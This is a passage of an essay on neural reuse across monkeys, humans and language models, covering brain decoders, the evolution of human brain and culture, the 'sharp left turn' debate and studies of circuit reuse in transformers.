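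People also make distinctions that this region doesn't emphasize. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, compared its activity with people's judgments of how similar the objects were. The two partly agreed, but people made further distinctions between humans and other animals and between natural and man-made things. Activity in this region alone would therefore not fully show how a person thinks about objects. The human region's activity was more similar to the monkey region's activity than to the human judgments.

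### Watching the same Western

A film engages much more of the brain than a series of photographs does. In *Interspecies activity correlations reveal functional correspondence between monkey and human brain areas*, Mantini, Hasson and colleagues (2012) showed half an hour of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* to four macaques and 24 people. If activity in a monkey area and a human area rises and falls at the same moments, the two areas are probably responding to the same things in the film.

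The earliest visual areas matched well between monkeys and humans, as did MT, an area that responds to motion. But another visual area, V3A, did not match the human area of the same name, so relying on position would have been misleading. Activity in monkey V3A was most like activity in a different part of human visual cortex, while human V3A behaved more like monkey MT.

How much an area had grown didn't predict whether its function had moved. V3A had no functional match where anatomists expected one, even though its region is only about three times as large in humans as in macaques, compared with an average of ten times across the cortex. A parietal area involved in grasping did have a match in the expected place, although its region had expanded about twentyfold.

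Mantini, Corbetta and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionarily Novel Functional Networks in the Human Brain?*, extended the comparison to whole networks. They scanned people and macaques at rest, grouped brain areas whose activity rose and fell together, and found 14 networks in humans and 12 in monkeys. Eleven pairs matched in location. They then used the film to check whether the networks in each pair also responded alike.

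Five pairs matched consistently: two for vision and one each for hearing, movement and attention. Four showed no similarity, including the language network and two prefrontal networks. The other two pairs matched in only one of the three film clips.

Three human networks had no monkey network that matched them in location. One of them, which included the insula, responded somewhat like a monkey movement network during one clip. The other two, in the left and right frontal and parietal lobes, did not respond like anything in the monkey brain. An observer would especially want to understand these two, because they include part of the intraparietal sulcus, which is also active during mathematics and programming.

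The evidence suggests that these two networks are new, but it isn't strong. The monkeys couldn't follow the dialogue or the plot, so networks that help people follow a story might respond differently in monkeys even if they work the same way in both species. *Monkey in the middle*, a review of resting scans, does propose a macaque counterpart for a human "executive" network. But its macaques were anaesthetized, and Brain/MINDS's *Probing Brain Function in Awake Monkey* (2026) warns that anaesthesia makes it difficult to compare them with awake people.

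A comparison is fairer when both species can do the task. In *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, Mione et al. had people and macaques solve a maze with eye movements. According to a reviewer's summary, the active areas corresponded well overall but differed notably in the outer part of the frontal lobe. The overall correspondence fits the earlier evidence that macaques have a counterpart of the multiple-demand network.

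Newer studies find that vision carries over best, but their results differ on how well position predicts function in higher areas. Vinken and colleagues compared recordings from macaque face areas with human scans for the same 700 photographs. Earlier researchers had proposed three ways to pair the face areas, and the results favoured the one that anatomical alignment predicts. But Braunlich, Duyck and colleagues (2026), in *Translating functional brain activity between humans and monkeys*, found that higher macaque visual areas shared more information with lower human ones, especially during films. They also identified possible macaque precursors of the human regions for reading and for thinking about other minds. An observer could have studied such precursors but would have had no reason to label one "reading".

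### From monkeys' arms to brain implants

Brain implants for paralysed people are the clearest practical success of monkey research. In 1982 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues reported that many neurons in a monkey's motor cortex have a preferred direction of arm movement. Their firing rate roughly follows a simple rule:

firing rate = baseline + *k* cos(θ − θ₀)

Here θ is the direction of the movement, θ₀ is the neuron's preferred direction, and *k* is how strongly direction affects it. With a baseline of 20 pulses a second and a *k* of 15, the neuron fires 35 times a second for its preferred direction, 20 times for a movement at right angles and five times for the opposite one. A program that knows the preferred directions of many neurons can combine their rates to estimate where the arm is going. (Neuroscientists still dispute whether these neurons really represent direction or something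 closer to muscle activity, but the decoding works either way.)

By the early 2000s, monkeys in several laboratories could move cursors with their brain activity. In 2006 Leigh Hochberg and colleagues described a man, paralysed three years earlier, who did the same with 96 electrodes in his motor cortex. Neurons there still responded when he tried to move his hand. In 2013 Jennifer Collinger and colleagues reported that a paralysed woman could reach and grasp with a robotic arm. Some of the same researchers had earlier trained monkeys to feed themselves with one.

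The electrodes, the decoding methods and the finding about direction all carried over from monkeys, but the preferred directions of individual neurons did not. Surgeons can't choose which neurons an electrode will pick up, so Hochberg's team had the man imagine following a moving cursor while the software learned how each recorded neuron responded. The signals also change from day to day. *SPINT* (2025) describes tests on two monkeys and one person in which every new recording session includes a few trials for recalibrating the decoder.

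Researchers can now also reuse part of a fitted decoder on a new animal. Ryoo, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable, real-time neural decoding with hybrid state-space models*, trained a decoder on 140 sessions of monkeys reaching for targets. It represents each neuron by a list of numbers learned from data. To use the decoder on a new animal, researchers can learn only the new neurons' numbers and a setting for each session, typically less than 1% of the decoder's parameters, and keep the rest fixed.

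When the researchers adapted one version of the decoder this way to a monkey that wasn't in the original training data, it explained 87% of the variation in hand velocity. Training a decoder from scratch on that monkey gave 89%, and retraining all of the old decoder gave 90%. So even between monkeys, the old decoder was most useful as a starting point for further training.

The same approach works across species. Ryoo and colleagues retrained their monkey decoder on recordings from a paralysed person who imagined writing letters, and it did better than one trained only on the human data. *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding* (2026) reports the same effect with a newer decoder, whose accuracy rose from 95.3% to 97.7% with monkey training, which halved the errors. The monkey data helped but weren't essential, since the newer decoder was already accurate without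 them. Monkeys don't write, so the decoders can't have learned letters from them. They probably learned more general patterns in how motor cortex activity changes over time.

More data from other brains can only help so much. Ye et al. (2025), in *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, trained a decoder on 2,000 hours of recordings from monkeys and people. It improved results on eight tasks, but they doubt that more training of this kind would overcome the differences between recordings. An earlier version of the paper explains why, using the example of two neurons, one that fires for leftward movement and one for rightward. The decoder can't learn which is which in a new individual from other brains' data, however much it has. A poster on the work, *Neural Data Transformer 3*, reports that the earlier training helped when researchers had up to 90 minutes of data from the new individual.

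### Why language decoders need human data

Some devices that restore speech read the movements a person is trying to make, so they build on the monkey research. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues placed electrodes in the brain of a woman who could no longer speak clearly because of ALS, a progressive disease. Software estimated which speech sounds she was attempting, and a language model turned them into likely sentences at 62 words a minute. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, about one word in four was wrong. The useful signals came from premotor cortex, while electrodes in area 44, part of Broca's area, provided almost no information about what she was trying to say.

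The electrodes and general approach came from monkey research, but monkeys couldn't provide recordings of a brain producing words. Ryoo and colleagues used monkey data to improve handwriting decoding, but trained their speech decoder on human recordings. *BrainWhisperer*, a speech decoder from 2026, builds on a large AI model that had already learned to recognize recorded speech. Its abstract describes transfer between people as unexplored for decoders of this kind.

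Other decoders are designed to recover meaning. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues had three people each listen to 16 hours of stories in a scanner. They fitted a separate model for each person to predict brain activity from a language model's representation of the words heard. To decode a new story, they used a language model to generate possible continuations and kept those whose predicted activity best matched the scan. The output often captured the gist in different words. When a speaker said she didn't have her driver's license yet, the decoder produced a sentence about someone who hadn't started learning to drive.

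A decoder fitted to one of these people barely worked on another. In 2025 Tang and Huth largely solved this by aligning a new person's brain activity with that of earlier participants. This took about an hour of scanning, even if the new person only watched silent films. Monkeys can watch silent films too, so researchers could try the same alignment between species. The alignment might transfer what both species see in the film, but a monkey has no responses to sentences for the decoder to learn from.

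Methods that need neither surgery nor fMRI also rely on human data. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used electrical and magnetic recordings from 723 people who read or heard five million words in three languages. Their decoder could identify some words that weren't in its training data. *Brain-CLIPLM* recovers keywords from electrical recordings and has a language model write a sentence around them, so part of its fluent output comes from the language model rather than the brain.

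A language model's success at predicting brain activity doesn't show that the activity is about language. *Monkey See, Model Knew* reports that language models accurately predict activity in the visual cortex of macaques, which have no language. The models have presumably learned that cats resemble dogs more than hammers, and activity in a macaque's visual cortex reflects the same similarity.

Studying monkeys can still help us understand simpler abilities that language may use. Bergeron suggested looking in the macaque's version of Broca's area for an operation that picks out patterns in sequences. *Auditory sequence processing reveals evolutionarily conserved regions of frontal cortex* found that sounds in the wrong order activated corresponding frontal regions in macaques and people. But areas 44 and 45 were more involved in monkeys than in people, while a neighbouring region responded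 more reliably in both species. This supports the idea that an ability to process sequences is older than language, but it doesn't show that human grammar uses that ability.

### Parts, connections and contents

Knowledge of individual brain areas in monkeys has carried over to humans best for sensory and motor areas. Even there, researchers have to check which monkey area matches which human area. Duyck, Braunlich and colleagues (2025) note in *Using a Cross-Species Common Space Approach* that the matches for some early visual areas are still disputed.

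The evidence on connections is mixed. *Connectivity reveals homology between the visual systems* compared the functional coupling of each of 20 human visual regions with that of each of 10 macaque regions, and found that 153 of the 200 pairs were similar. If most regions resemble most others, similarity on this measure doesn't show which ones correspond.

In other parts of the brain, the connections between areas differ more between humans and monkeys. The default mode network is a set of areas active when people let their minds wander. According to Vanderbilt University's *International collaboration reveals how the human brain evolved to harness abstract thought*, these areas form two weakly connected systems in macaques, marmosets and mouse lemurs, but one linked system in humans. The researchers suggest that this link helped make abstract thought possible. They didn't study apes, so the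 link could have evolved before the human lineage split from that of other apes.

Knowledge of what monkey brains represent carries over to human brains when both species represent the same thing, such as the difference between a face and a hammer. For letters, words and stories, researchers needed examples from people. This supports Soares's claim that tools for reading the earlier brain would be inadequate for reading the new thoughts. But it also shows that old methods can make reading them much easier, since researchers didn't have to reinvent electrodes or decoding for each new ability.

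### The researchers already knew the language

The main weakness of this test is that neuroscientists understood human language before they tried to decode it. They could label a recording by asking the participant to imagine writing the letter "a", or by playing a story whose words they knew, and they could tell when the decoder was wrong. Soares's observer could do none of this at first, and would have to learn the language as well as find it in the brain. The success of human language decoders is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the observer could catch up.

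In other ways the neuroscientists had a harder job than the observer, who could follow our actual ancestors and might have recorded far more of the brain than a few hundred electrodes can.

Researchers trying to read an advanced AI could make labeled examples, as neuroscientists do, if the AI still used human concepts, but they couldn't do so for a concept that no person had yet understood. They might also have much less time than the 24 years between Georgopoulos's work on monkeys and Hochberg's work with a patient.

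## Was the human leap a change in brains or in culture?

Brains and culture both changed, but largely at different times. The human brain reached about its present size by 300,000 years ago and its present outer shape by about 35,000 years ago. Farming, writing, topology and rockets all came later. Comparing ape and human brains can therefore help explain what made science possible, but it can't show the brain reorganizing as science arose, because the brain people inherited was hardly changing by then.

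### How the brain grew

Brains don't fossilize, so researchers measure the space inside skulls. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) reports that this volume grew about fourfold over seven million years. The growth was very irregular and happened separately in at least three lineages of our genus, *Homo*.

In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 skulls to see whether brains grew in jumps as new species appeared. They found that, relative to body size, brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in the more recent ones. This would fit a feedback loop in which larger brains supported richer culture, which made larger brains more useful. Tattersall and colleagues doubt that social life drove the growth, because the growth was so uneven. Neither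 pattern shows what caused the growth, but neither includes a sudden jump around the time people began to farm or do science.

The brain's shape may have changed later than its size. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, made virtual casts of the inside of fossil skulls from 20 members of our species. The oldest skulls, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, held about 1,400 millilitres, which is normal today, but were long and low like a Neanderthal's. Later skulls were rounder, with bulges over the parietal lobe and the cerebellum. Only skulls less than 35,000 years old fully matched the shape of those of people today. According to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently*, the parietal lobe helps with numbers and tool use, and the brain became rounder roughly as signs of modern behaviour appeared in the archaeological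 record.

The human skull could have become rounder without a change in the brain. In *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022) suspected that the face caused the change. The brain nearly stops growing by about age six, but the face and the base of the skull keep growing and can alter the shape of the braincase. If early brains were different, the difference should already be visible in children's skulls. Three fossil children from 100,000 to 160,000 years ago showed no significant difference from living children (p = 0.36), whereas adults from the same sites did differ from living adults (p = 0.002).

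Three children are too few to rule out a modest difference, and all three were near the edge of the modern range. Face size also didn't explain everything, because two of the adults still stood out after the researchers adjusted for it. But the comparison tests the right thing, and it makes a late change in the brain less likely. Neubauer's *The evolution of modern human brain organization* had argued that the face couldn't be the cause because faces looked modern long before skulls became round. Zollikofer and colleagues found that early faces had roughly the modern shape but were much larger, so both observations could be correct.

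Population history also gives us reason to doubt that a late change was essential for abstract thought. The ancestors of some living people in southern Africa began to separate from the ancestors of everyone else well over 100,000 years ago, and children from every population can learn mathematics. This capacity probably existed before the separation, although it could have spread later through interbreeding.

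### When knowledge began to accumulate

Cumulative culture is knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to, until it includes things nobody could have invented alone. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to date its origin by counting the steps needed to make stone tools. To estimate what a toolmaker could manage without cumulative culture, they counted the steps in tools made by other primates and inexperienced people, and in tools made by striking stones at random.

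Until 1.8 million years ago, making a stone tool took one to six steps, no more than in these comparisons. It took four to seven steps over the next 1.2 million years, and five to 18 after that, according to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors depended on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. Cumulative culture could be older, since most wooden tools have rotted away and songs and hunting methods leave little trace.

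| Years ago | Brain | Culture |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | Growing, but much smaller than ours | Stone tools that take up to six steps |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | Larger, with expanded frontal and parietal association cortex | Tools that take up to seven steps |
| 600,000 to 300,000 | Reaches modern size | Tools that can take many more steps |
| 100,000 to 35,000 | Braincase becomes rounder, perhaps without a change in the brain | Modern behaviour gradually appears |
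| Past 12,000 | No known major change | Farming, writing and science |

In the earlier periods, brains and culture are hard to separate. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews ways in which each could have driven the other for more than two million years. For example, tools may have given early humans a richer diet, which could feed a larger brain, and humans with larger brains could then invent better ways to hunt. Key admits that it is often impossible to tell which came first.

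Changes in the brain and changes in culture are much easier to tell apart in the last period. Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, and people walked on the moon 282 years later, only about eleven generations. Genes did keep changing after farming began. Key cites adults' ability to digest milk and a blood trait that protects against malaria. Natural selection could also have made small changes to the brain in that time, but nobody has linked the rise of science to one.

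Language probably arose while brains and culture were both changing, though nobody knows exactly when. New wiring, such as the stronger link between the arcuate fascicle and the temporal lobe, may have appeared along with new thoughts. But the leap to topology and rocketry reorganized the brain only in the sense that each student's brain changes while learning them.

### Pope's bottleneck

Soares agrees that technology accumulated in culture, and he sees this as a warning because humans gained most of their abilities through a different process from the one that built their brains. He expects that an AI's largest gains will also come from outside gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors. The AI's makers would then have much less control over what it became.

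*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that humans leapt ahead by teaching the next generation what they had learned. Other animals also learn throughout their lives, but almost all of that learning disappears when they die, so their species improve only as fast as their genes change.

Pope estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution. The comparison is loose because nobody knows whether one update to a brain contributes as much as one round of natural selection. But if Pope overestimates the ratio by a factor of 100, culture would still be about 1,000 times as fast.

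Evolution tried out millions of slightly different designs and deleted what each one learned, whereas AI developers spend most of their computing power on training large models. Pope therefore sees no billionfold waste of learning in AI development that a small change could suddenly fix. He argues that evolution is a poor warning about AI because AI developers don't share the flaw that made the human leap possible.

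He concludes that evolution shouldn't affect our forecasts about AI at all if we understand what caused the human leap and if AI development lacks that cause. He still thinks AI could advance quickly if AIs do AI research or gather their own training data. But he expects those gains to be less abrupt than the human leap, and he thinks researchers could run experiments along the way.

### Do we understand the cause?

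Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, rejects the first condition. Passing on what you have learned is so useful that ways of doing it have evolved many times, including imitation and teaching by parents. If losing what each generation had learned were all that held animals back, he argues, other species should have made a similar leap.

Later experiments support his point that other animals can learn a lot from one another. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of chimpanzees a puzzle box that none of them opened in three months. They then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned to open it. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports a similar result with a two-step puzzle. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*,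 Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude that neither accurate copying nor gradual accumulation is unique to humans.

Pope answered Kulveit that other animals' ways of passing on knowledge already carry as much as they can. Suppose chimpanzees and humans both start with 50 skills. Each generation of chimpanzees teaches the next the same 50, while each generation of humans passes on everything it inherited plus one new skill. After 1,000 generations, the chimpanzees still have 50 skills and the humans have 1,050.

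This difference is real, but it doesn't explain why only humans kept adding skills. Morgan and Feldman think human culture is distinctive because it has no obvious limit to what it can include. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan suggests that other animals may find it hard to imagine long sequences of actions or goals within goals. If so, a change in how our ancestors thought, and perhaps in their brains, made human culture possible. Kulveit raises another possibility, that our ancestors stumbled on a cultural invention that set off the rest. Crossing that kind of threshold could produce a sudden leap even if they had long been able to pass on knowledge.

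Kulveit thinks we understand the human leap too poorly to learn much from it about whether AI will make a similar one. This seems the most defensible position so far.

### Does AI lack the cause?

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz mainly attacks Pope's second condition. He argues that AIs improving AI research would be much like people working out how to educate others, and AIs gathering training data much like people creating lessons for their children. Pope credits these kinds of activity for the human leap. If an AI could do a human researcher's job, and many fast copies of it could work at once, Mowshowitz sees no reason why progress couldn't speed up by orders of magnitude.

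He adds that human eras have been getting shorter. Farming societies lasted for millennia, industrial ones for centuries and the information age for decades, so a transition to superintelligence within a few years would fit the pattern. This is only suggestive, since the pattern depends on how one divides history into eras.

Pope himself named AI research as a possible route to fast progress, so the comparison with education doesn't refute him. But it weakens the contrast he draws with culture, because AIs that did such research would help produce their own successors. Large experiments would still take time and computing power no matter how quickly an AI thinks, which could keep the acceleration well below what culture achieved.

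Mowshowitz also argues that evolution must be at least some evidence about how AI will advance. If civilization had developed through millions of years of slow, steady progress, we would expect AI to advance more smoothly. Since it didn't develop that way, we should expect AI progress to be at least a little less smooth.

Pope answered in terms of probability. Let G be the hypothesis that learning systems in general tend to make sudden leaps. The human leap supports G only if it would have been less likely without G. Suppose you give G a 30% chance before considering humans, and that a human leap was certain if G is true. Bayes' rule gives the chance of G afterwards:

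0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × *b*)

Here *b* is the chance that humans would have made the leap even if G is false. If *b* is 0.1, the chance of G rises to 81%. If *b* is 0.5, it rises to 46%, and if *b* is 0.9, it rises only to 32%. Pope reads Soares as putting *b* near 0. Pope himself puts it near 1 because he thinks the bottleneck explains everything. Mowshowitz is right that the leap is some evidence for G unless *b* is exactly 1, but Pope could be right that the evidence is very weak. If Kulveit is correct that we don't understand what caused the leap, we can't justify a value of *b* near 0 or 1.

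### Byrnes's three ingredients

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope's explanation leaves out most of what makes progress possible. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, published in January 2025, he lists three ingredients:

1. People generate ideas and pass them on.
2. They select the good ones.
3. They keep building on those, with no fixed end.

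Pope concentrates on the first ingredient. Language models can already take in an enormous amount of human knowledge, so he thinks they are past the bottleneck. Byrnes replies that a system with only the first ingredient can keep up with human knowledge and add a little to it, especially if people check its work, but that a system with all three could go far beyond it.

Selection can test an idea against the world, as natural selection does with every mutation, or it can rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else you know. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. They need no new data, and for most of history they had no proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Their judgment also improves as they work.

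Byrnes expected AI to make progress in mathematics, because a proof assistant can supply the judgment that an AI lacks. Nothing similar exists for philosophy, military strategy or running a business. He wrote that AI hadn't yet proved any long-standing conjecture by itself, and that public AI models didn't combine the three ingredients to any significant degree. A person who spots a mistake can permanently change their mind, but a language model could revise its ideas only within a single conversation or when its makers trained it further.

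### What AI mathematics did to his argument

The remark about conjectures is now out of date, because AI settled many famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. This doesn't undermine Byrnes's argument, since he never claimed that AI couldn't do this. If anything, the results support his view that an AI able to generate ideas and reliably select among them can go well beyond what people already know. They also count against treating the earlier lack of such proofs as a sign that AI would stay close to its training data.

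It is harder to tell whether the models have discernment of their own. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it is worth taking. To find a long proof for a problem that experts had failed to solve for decades, a system almost certainly needs some sense of which ideas are promising. So it is no longer plausible that AI lacks discernment in mathematics.

The models may have acquired that sense by practising on problems with checkable answers, so it might not extend to subjects that lack such answers. When Byrnes wrote his review, models trained this way had improved on new scientific and technical problems, but he had heard that they had become slightly worse at poetry. The poetry claim is hearsay about older models, but it is roughly what his account predicts for systems whose judgment depends heavily on outside checks.

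The third ingredient is the least settled. Once a proof is published, other people and AIs can build on it, and developers can train later models on it. Discoveries by AI can therefore accumulate even if the model that made them learns nothing permanent. Human knowledge also outlives the people who discover it. But when accumulation depends on publication and new training runs, people have more opportunities to inspect what is being added than they would if a single AI could keep learning on its own.

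### Old circuits, new thoughts

Reading, mathematics and programming all rely on brain areas that have counterparts in monkeys. This evidence for neural reuse counts against replacement, which is the worst case for the observer in the brain-imaging story.

Knowing which circuits evolution kept tells us much less about the thoughts they now support. If an observer had mapped the brain of someone who lived 20,000 years ago, when the inherited brain was modern by anyone's account, the map would include the parietal areas that respond to number, which mathematicians still use today, but no trace of topology. The same problem would arise with two people alive today if only one had studied topology. The difference between them comes from teachers and books, so an observer who knew which circuits evolution kept still couldn't tell what the one who had studied topology was thinking.

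This is awkward for Soares, who expects an AI's largest gains to come from outside gradient descent. If they come from the AI building up notes, tools and discoveries while the numbers in its network stay fixed, an accurate map of the network's parts and connections would stay accurate. Researchers might still meet concepts their detectors had never covered, but they would be looking for them in a familiar network and could also try to read the notes. If the gains come from more training instead, the network changes, and the old map stays accurate only for whatever the training leaves in place.

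## Do trained networks reuse their parts, and how does training differ from evolution?

Language models reuse their larger parts for many tasks, while their individual neurons are far more specialized. A model trained from scratch starts with no earlier mechanisms to preserve. When developers instead train an existing model further, most of its mechanisms usually keep working, although the training method doesn't guarantee this.

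Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. MLP blocks process the information at each word separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons. Every component reads from a shared stream of numbers and adds its result back to that stream. A circuit in a model is the set of parts that causes a particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers. Researchers find circuits by changing the activity of different parts and checking how the model's answer changes.

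### One circuit for two puzzles

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gave early evidence that one circuit can serve two tasks, using GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019. In the names task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert are at school and that Robert gives a ring to someone, and it has to name Matthew as the recipient. In the colours task, it reads about several objects on a table, such as a blue pencil and a black necklace, and has to give the colour of one of them.

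Both tasks involve spotting a repeated word and using it to choose which of several options to copy. The model uses a repeated name to rule out a person and a repeated object to find the right colour. Of the 32 most important attention heads in the two circuits, 25 were in both.

The model got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. The heads that rule out wrong names were also active on these questions, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is close to what Anderson means by reuse, because the heads performed their usual operation for a different purpose.

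The researchers chose these tasks because they seemed to need similar steps, so the result can't show how common reuse is. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming that reuse will or won't occur in a new setting.

### Do unrelated tasks share parts?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared six tasks in five models of up to four billion parameters. The tasks included addition, logic, the names task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they identified the most important 10% of components. They defined the task's circuit as the components that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples.

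They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts in the two combined. If each circuit has 10 parts and they share seven, they have 13 distinct parts in total, so the index is 7/13, or 0.54. The index for Merullo's two circuits is 25/32, or 0.78.

By one method of finding circuits, the average index for two different tasks was 0.56, which means that circuits of equal size would share about 70% of their parts. Li and Subramani also switched circuits off, and found that removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Most of what looks like an "addition circuit" is therefore just as important for answering science questions. But addition had some parts of its own. Removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated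 95% of the models' accuracy at addition and 25% of their accuracy at the other tasks.

At the level of individual neurons, by contrast, the circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except those for two sets of science questions from the same source. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its score by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons did.

These results are compatible because an MLP block contains so many neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP blocks. A block in Gemma 2 2B, another of the models, has 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without using the same neurons. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain scans, because each small cube in a scan also contains many neurons, and averaging across people makes the problem worse. In both fields, finer measurements have found more specialization.

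But a network's circuits also look less stable when measured more finely. In a typical example, 88.6% of the important components belonged to the task's general circuit, compared with 3.9% of the important neurons. A list of "addition neurons" would therefore miss most of the neurons that matter for any particular sum.

Li and Subramani estimated the importance of each part in two ways. For the same task, the two methods produced component circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, less than the overlap between different tasks under the first method. Some of the apparent reuse could therefore come from the method. The contrast between components and neurons is more secure because it appeared with both methods.

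### Do capable models divide up their work as brains do?

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. The team included Evelina Fedorenko, who led much of the work on the brain's language network. They sorted 46 tasks into four domains that depend on different brain networks in people: language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

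Every problem came in two versions with different answers. For example, "the keys on the table" needs "are", while "the key on the table" needs "is". The researchers scored each neuron with a simple formula:

score = (activity on version 1 − activity on version 2) × effect of the neuron on the answer

Suppose a neuron's activity is 5 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each unit of activity shifts the answer by 0.5. Its score is (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 2. A neuron with the same difference in activity but no effect on the answer scores 0.

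The researchers then compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Across the six models, the average overlap on the Jaccard index was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. They also replaced the activity of each task's top neurons with activity from the wrong version of a problem while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% if the second task was in the same domain and by 2.5% if it wasn't. The pattern was weakest for social reasoning, where the difference could have been due to chance.

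The separation depends on how many neurons one counts. Among the top 5% of neurons, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Even the 3.0% overlap is well above the roughly 0.1% or less expected from two random sets of that size. So the most important neurons for each kind of task are fairly specialized, and they work alongside many others that serve several kinds.

Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which handled the language tasks well but failed at reasoning. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. This could mean that a network reorganizes as it becomes more capable.

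That conclusion goes too far, because the large models did not develop from GPT-2. They have about 200 to 1,000 times as many parameters, were trained on different data, and received extra training to follow instructions. We can learn less about ancestry from this comparison than from comparing macaques with humans, which share an ancestor.

GPT-2 also showed little reasoning for the scoring method to detect. The method identifies neurons that make the model answer the two versions differently, but GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. The result is good evidence that separate groups of reasoning neurons accompany the ability to reason, but it doesn't show what happens to existing neurons when a network acquires that ability.

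### Following a single network

To find out, Li and Li trained a small model called Pythia-410M and applied Han's method at every training step (*Pre-carved Niches*, 2026). The top neurons for two grammar tasks, involving regular plurals such as "boys" and irregular ones such as "axes", overlapped by about 15% before training and by more than half after about 80 steps. Most of the increase came in two bursts. Lasting overlap grew only among language tasks, which the model was starting to learn, and not among physics tasks, on which it made little progress.

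This fits the idea that specialization develops along with ability, but the evidence is thin. Li and Li followed two training runs for at most 165 steps, whereas the original Pythia models trained for 143,000. The overlap before training is also a reason for caution, because an untrained network hasn't learned anything, so any neurons it "shares" between two tasks must reflect similarities in the sentences. Han and colleagues checked for this in their own results and found that similarity in the wording or meaning of the problems reproduced the four domains much less well than neuron overlap did.

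Sometimes a jump in ability does come with a new part. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, they help the model predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how these heads form during a short period of training, just as the model becomes much better at using information from earlier in a text. They then become useful for other purposes, and both of Merullo's circuits contain them. In this case, an observer would have had to notice a new part, but could then have recognized it in many later abilities.

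Once a circuit exists, its components may change roles while the overall procedure stays the same, as *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports for the names task. Larger models were more stable, although the components of some circuits changed considerably even late in training. A description of the network's steps would therefore stay accurate for longer than a list of which head performs each one.

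After a language model's initial training, developers usually train it further, for example to follow instructions. This resembles the case of the network that researchers retrained to read, and it is the closest AI comes to an old brain acquiring new uses. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several studies in which such training mostly strengthened or reused existing circuits. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports that models before and after instruction training shared many of their most important connections, although the ranking of those connections changed.

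A model can keep an old part but stop using it in the same way. In 2024 Andrew Lee and colleagues studied a version of GPT-2 trained to avoid toxic language. The model still had the parts that promoted toxic language, but it had learned to bypass them. Someone who inspected only those parts might have concluded that the training had failed.

### Changing every weight at once

A network's weights are the numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another. At each step, gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every weight, then adjusts them all slightly. Evolution involves no such calculation and depends on random mutations.

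Reuse is less necessary in training than in evolution. Suppose a new circuit would work only if a thousand weights changed in a coordinated way. Random changes would almost never produce that combination, so evolution would do better to modify something that already worked. Gradient descent can move all thousand weights in useful directions in a single step.

But gradient descent also tends to favour existing parts. It makes small changes based on the network's current errors, so it barely changes a part that has almost no effect on the answer and more strongly reinforces one that already helps a little. If a new task resembles an old one, adapting the old circuit will often be the quickest way to improve. This probably explains why additional training reuses so much, though most of these studies involve modest changes in ability, much smaller than the leap Soares describes.

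### What protects an old ability?

Gradient descent reduces errors only on the examples that developers provide, so training can erase an ability those examples don't use. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that involved adding one, then only on sums that involved adding two. It quickly lost the ability to do the first set. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

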